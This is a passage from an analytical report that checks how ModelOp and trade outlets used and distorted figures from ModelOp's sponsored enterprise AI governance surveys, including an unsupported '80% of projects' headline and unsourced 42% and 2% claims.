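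ModelOp combines manual and projected figures, which have little in common. A finance department that compares the cost of processing invoices before and after introducing an AI system has measured a return by hand, while a projection is a forecast that may never come true. Combining the two makes returns measured without automation look unsupported by evidence. The share relying only on projections would be more informative.

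Genpact, a business services company, asked 2,005 executives a stricter question. *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (Mills, 2026) reports that only 15% said their organisation had fully connected its AI investments to specific profit-and-loss outcomes. On average, respondents estimated that 49% of the AI initiatives they had funded in the past two years had delivered the expected value. Many of those estimates must have been fairly rough, since so few respondents could trace results to the accounts. Genpact sells services in this area too, but its larger survey supports ModelOp's point that companies often cannot demonstrate the return on their AI.

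### Whether governance speeds up deployment

ModelOp's most commercially valuable claim is that governance makes deployment faster. Its 2025 press release says the report shows how early adoption of governance "correlates with faster deployment and stronger return on investment". The release gives no figure for the correlation, no deployment times for early and late adopters, and no definition of "early". Foley went further, writing that the findings and ModelOp's work with clients "prove" that governance does not slow innovation. According to Foley, companies that introduce governance early can halve their time to production and manage more than ten times as many models.

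Corinium could have started by comparing the 23 or so respondents who had standardised processes with the remaining 77, and publishing how many in each group usually reached production within six months. With groups that small, the difference would have to be more than about 23 percentage points to rule out chance. Even then, governance might not be the cause, since a company with more money and experience may be better at both governance and deployment.

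The quantitative evidence is a case study of one financial services firm, which ModelOp says cut its issue resolution time by 80% and halved its time to market. These figures may well be accurate, but the public accounts don't give the original times, the number of projects or what else the firm changed, and they don't compare it with a similar firm that didn't use the software. ModelOp also chose which customer to feature. The case shows that a firm can speed up after buying a platform, but not how often this happens or how much of the improvement came from the platform.

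ModelOp (2026) advertised getting AI systems into production ten times faster, whereas the tenfold gain in Foley's earlier post was in the number of models a company could manage.

ModelOp reported that in 2025, 44% of respondents said the governance process was too slow and 24% called it overwhelming. The company attributes these complaints to manual, badly organised governance and says automation would help. This is reasonable, but it replaces the claim that governance speeds up deployment with the claim that better-organised governance delays it less.

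Gartner made a larger comparison in a 2025 survey of 360 organisations. Those that had deployed AI governance platforms were 3.4 times as likely to achieve high effectiveness in AI governance as those that had not. This comparison measures effectiveness, not speed, and companies that already governed AI well may have been the most likely to buy a platform. The ratio also doesn't show the underlying shares, because 34% against 10% and 85% against 25% would both produce it.

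In the Stanford HAI figures from McKinsey's survey, 19% of respondents said their responsible AI policies had led to faster time to market and 16% said slower, up from 14% and 12% the previous year. Most reported no change in speed. With about 500 organisations in the survey, the three-point gap could easily be chance. The survey covered policies of all kinds, and companies with automated platforms might have done better.

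## How the press, analysts and ModelOp used the findings

Most accounts of the surveys come from ModelOp, partners that helped produce the surveys, or writers who worked from ModelOp's text. Journalists have rarely checked the figures or asked outsiders about them.

### Reprints, partner content and reporting

ModelOp (2021) listed the coverage of its first survey. The "key syndications" were copies of ModelOp's press release on Yahoo Finance, AP, Bloomberg and TMCnet. The copy on TMCnet, a technology news site, still describes the company as "the pioneer of ModelOps software for major enterprises" (ModelOp, 2021). The list's Business of Data entry refers to "our survey" because Corinium publishes Business of Data. The list also includes a Forbes article about AI projects, but the extract ModelOp chose from it mentions neither the company nor the survey.

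Ryan Daws's article for the trade site AI News, *State of ModelOps* (2021), came closer to reporting. It disclosed that Corinium had run the survey on ModelOp's behalf and added that EU rules might lead more companies to see compliance as a barrier. But it used the figures ModelOp (2021) had released a day earlier and quoted only Stu Bailey of ModelOp and Skip McCormick, then at BNY Mellon.

Two of ModelOp's figures changed slightly in press coverage. ModelOp reported that 90% of respondents had a ModelOps budget or expected one within 12 months, but the AI News headline described all 90% as expecting one, although 51% already had one. ModelOp also reported that 76% rated cost reduction as at least very important, including 42% who called it crucial. Daws left out "at least", so the two percentages look like separate answers that add up to 118%.

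A trade article used the 2022 survey as background for explaining the difference between ModelOps and MLOps, the practices and tools that help data scientists build, test and improve models. The article reports that 38% of companies could answer executives' questions about returns, which matches ModelOp's highlights, and that 51% had pilots but nothing in production, one point below Corinium's figure. It also reports that 43% of respondents called their company ineffective at finding and fixing problems in good time. The one-point error doesn't affect the article's argument that companies struggle to run models.

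In 2024 the main article came from CDO Magazine, ModelOp's partner for that edition. It discloses the partnership in its first sentence and quotes ModelOp's Foley and the magazine's founder and publisher, Steve Wanamaker. That September Bitpipe, a download library on Computer Weekly's website, offered ModelOp's report to its members. Bitpipe's summary describes companies' governance capabilities as "not effective" because over half of respondents rated them only moderately effective, although just 23% had answered "not effective at all".

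The National Law Review, a US legal news site, ran the press release from ModelOp (2025) in full. Corinium published its own articles on the results. A week after the release, ModelOp (2025) promoted one as a "recent feature" under the title "Corinium Highlights ModelOp's AI Governance Benchmark Report", but did not mention that Corinium had carried out the survey.

### The "80% of projects" headline

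In June 2025 AI News published an article headlined "The AI execution gap: Why 80% of projects don't reach production". TAO Daily's *The AI execution gap* is a repost of it. The headline's claim does not appear in the text. The closest figures there are that more than 80% of enterprises had at least 51 generative AI projects at the proposal stage, and that 18% had put more than 20 models into production. The headline may come from misreading the first figure as a share of projects, or from subtracting the 18% from 100% and rounding, but both figures are shares of companies.

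Neither figure gives a failure rate, because the survey did not follow individual projects. Dividing one count by another can make the headline look right, but the result depends entirely on the numbers chosen. If a company has 60 proposals and 15 systems in production, 80% of its 75 projects are not in production. With 51 proposals and 19 systems in production, the share would be 73%, and with 200 and five it would be 98%. Both alternatives fit the survey's figures equally well.

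The only other hint of failure in the text is a remark that projects take six to 18 months "if they reach production at all". Foley had written nearly the same words in a post for ModelOp a month earlier, and the article follows that post almost point by point. Both open with the same forecast of $631 billion in AI spending and include the claims that the respondents work at Fortune 500 companies and that the barriers are structural, not technical. The survey figures also appear in much the same order.

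Some of the changes made the source harder to see. AI News attributed the phrase "time-to-market quagmire" to "experts", though it comes from the title of ModelOp's report. Foley wrote that a financial firm had halved its time to production after adopting ModelOp's platform, but AI News wrote that the firm did so "after implementing automated governance processes". AI News advises readers to "deploy platforms" that bring their tools under a single governance framework, but never mentions that ModelOp sells governance software.

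AI News also copied a mistake from Foley's post, the claim that 55% of enterprises rely on manual processes such as spreadsheets and email for intake. Corinium's *Why AI Leaders Should Enforce Governance at the Enterprise Level* gives 55% as the share of respondents who named replacing or scaling manual processes as a key challenge. That share could include companies that had already moved intake to software, and it would leave out companies content with their spreadsheets. Corinium elsewhere reports that 36% used manual processes to manage proposals, which is a better measure of how common those processes were. ModelOp published both figures within a week, 55% in Foley's post and 36% in its post about Corinium's article.

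The headline and the article then spread separately, as the wording of each version shows.

| Version | Claim |
|---|---|
| ModelOp's press release, May 2025 | 80% of enterprises had at least 51 generative AI use cases proposed; 72% had fewer than 20 AI use cases in production |
| Foley's post, May 2025 | More than 80% had at least 51 proposed; 18% had more than 20 models in production |
| AI News headline, June 2025 | 80% of projects don't reach production |
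| Rowe, June 2025 | Over 80% of organisations struggle to deploy more than 20 generative AI models |
| ForgeIQ, undated | Over 80% of enterprises are "toying with" at least 51 projects; 18% have launched more than 20 |

*The AI execution gap* (Rowe, 2025) kept the AI News headline above a summary labelled as AI-generated. The summary again gives the 80% as a share of organisations, but it treats every company with 20 or fewer models in production as struggling to deploy more, although some may not have wanted more than 20.

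ForgeIQ's *Bridging the AI Execution Gap*, an anonymous rewrite, drops the headline and keeps the two company figures. It also keeps the 55%, but describes it as "a shocking 55%" who rely "heavily" on manual methods. Its account of the case study is less accurate. ModelOp had reported that the financial firm cut the time it took to resolve issues by 80%, but ForgeIQ describes "an 80% reduction in issues resolved", which would mean the firm was fixing far fewer problems.

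ModelOp did not correct the headline. On 12 June it announced that AI News had "spotlighted" its report, and credited the article with material that is missing from the text TAO Daily reposted. The missing material includes a finding that only 21% of organisations give responsibility for AI governance to a dedicated executive, and a discussion of "minimum viable governance", ModelOp's name for a light set of controls that a company can introduce quickly. The 21% may be a garbled Gartner figure. ModelOp's *Who's Accountable in the Enterprise for AI and its Risks?* (2024) cites a Gartner statistic that 21% of companies *planned* to create a Chief AI Officer post.

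The same announcement quotes Foley as saying that the 2025 report found that 71% of enterprises had "no formalized governance structure for AI". That figure is not in the press release or in Corinium's articles. It is also hard to reconcile with Corinium's statement that every respondent had some kind of formal assurance process for generative AI, although a company could test its systems formally and still have no governance committee or written policy. Without the wording of the question, the 71% figure is not usable.

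### The 42% and 2% claims

The claim that 42% of leaders named unclear ownership as the top barrier to AI governance comes from a May 2025 post in which ModelOp (2025) announced that The AI Journal, another trade publication, had featured its research. ModelOp calls the report the 2025 edition in the post's title but the 2024 edition in the first paragraph.

The figure doesn't match anything ModelOp published from the 2024 survey. In ModelOp's longest summary of that edition, the ownership results show which executives or teams were accountable and do not rank barriers. ModelOp also ran a separate poll of a group of enterprise leaders in April 2024, but it asked which executive was accountable for AI risk rather than about barriers. The chief legal or compliance officer came first with 27.3%, while 21.2% did not know and 3% named a Chief AI Officer. The smallest group that produces those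 three percentages is 33 people (nine, seven and one).

The 2025 survey is a more likely source of the 42% figure. The lowest of the four leading barriers Corinium published, regulatory or compliance hurdles, was named by 43%, so a barrier named by 42% would rank fifth. If the figure came from this survey, it is correct, but it was wrong to call the barrier the top one. Corinium's article mentions unclear ownership as a possible result of leaving assurance to business units, but gives no percentage for it. Confirming the source would require the full table of answers.

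In CDO Magazine's article publicising the 2024 report, Foley states that "less than 2% of CEOs" can identify how their organisations use AI and what its risks are. This figure is very unlikely to have come from the survey, although readers would naturally assume it did because it appears between two paragraphs describing the study. ModelOp describes the respondents as leaders in AI, data, analytics and risk. Even if all of the nearly 150 had been chief executives, 2% of them would have been three people. The claim is also absent from the findings listed by ModelOp and on CDO Magazine's download page.

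In a 2024 ModelOp webinar, *Who's Accountable for AI and its Risks?*, Trier instead attributed the statistic to Julie Sweet, chief executive of the consultancy Accenture. Sweet made a similar remark in late 2023. BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes her as saying that most CEOs would still answer "no" if asked whether someone in their organisation could tell them where it used AI, what the risks were and how it was reducing them. "Most" could mean 60% or 98%, and Sweet was talking about whether CEOs have someone to ask rather than whether they know the answer themselves.

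Accenture (2024) reported that 2% of companies had "fully operationalized responsible AI" throughout their organisations. Someone may have combined that number with Sweet's remark, or Sweet may have given a percentage on another occasion. Either way, the statistic did not come from the survey it helped to publicise.

The claim became stricter as ModelOp repeated it. In January 2025, ModelOp (2025) reported that Foley had told Risk Management Magazine that fewer than 2% of CEOs had "full visibility" into AI use and its risks. ModelOp did not mention Accenture. A chief executive who knows the company's main AI systems and their dangers might meet the standard in the earlier version of the claim without having full visibility.

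### Analysts and the June 2026 announcement

No analyst firm, scholar or public body appears to have cited the surveys' results in its own research, though the general web searches behind this finding miss many academic papers. Sneider's guide to governance programmes cites the 2026 results, with a warning about who paid for them. Stanford HAI, which might have been expected to use such figures, took its data on responsible AI from McKinsey.

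Analysts have, however, written about ModelOp as a vendor. In May 2026 ModelOp (2026) announced its inclusion in *The Responsible AI Solutions Landscape*, an overview of suppliers by the research firm Forrester. A month later Gartner named the company a Visionary in its Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms, a chart that sorts vendors by their plans for the market and their ability to carry them out. Visionaries rank high on plans and lower on execution. In a companion report Gartner gave ModelOp 3.97 out of 5 for governing AI agents, tied with IBM for the highest score. These are judgements of the company and its software, which analysts can make without examining how ModelOp recruits survey respondents.

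In its announcement of 22 June 2026, ModelOp gives Gartner's definition of a governance platform and immediately cites "ModelOp's 2026 Enterprise AI Benchmark research" for the claim that enterprises "now manage hundreds of AI use cases" but that only a small fraction ever reach production and generate business value. The announcement clearly attributes this claim to ModelOp, but it gives no sample size and uses a different name for the research from those on the published report.

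The wording has also changed from the survey's. According to ModelOp's landing page, 67% of companies have between 101 and 250 proposed use cases. A company with 101 proposals falls in that group but does not "manage hundreds" of use cases. The claim about a small fraction comes from Corinium, which wrote that few ideas, pilots and experiments reach "sustained production" or deliver measurable value. Without "sustained", the claim covers first deployments as well. On the same page, Corinium describes companies as deploying use cases "faster than ever before", which would be odd if hardly any use cases reached a first launch.

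The announcement then promotes MADE, a ModelOp product launched that month, as a way to cut delivery "from months to days". It ends with Gartner's standard disclaimer that Gartner endorses no vendor and that its publications are opinions, not statements of fact. It includes no similar disclaimer about the survey.
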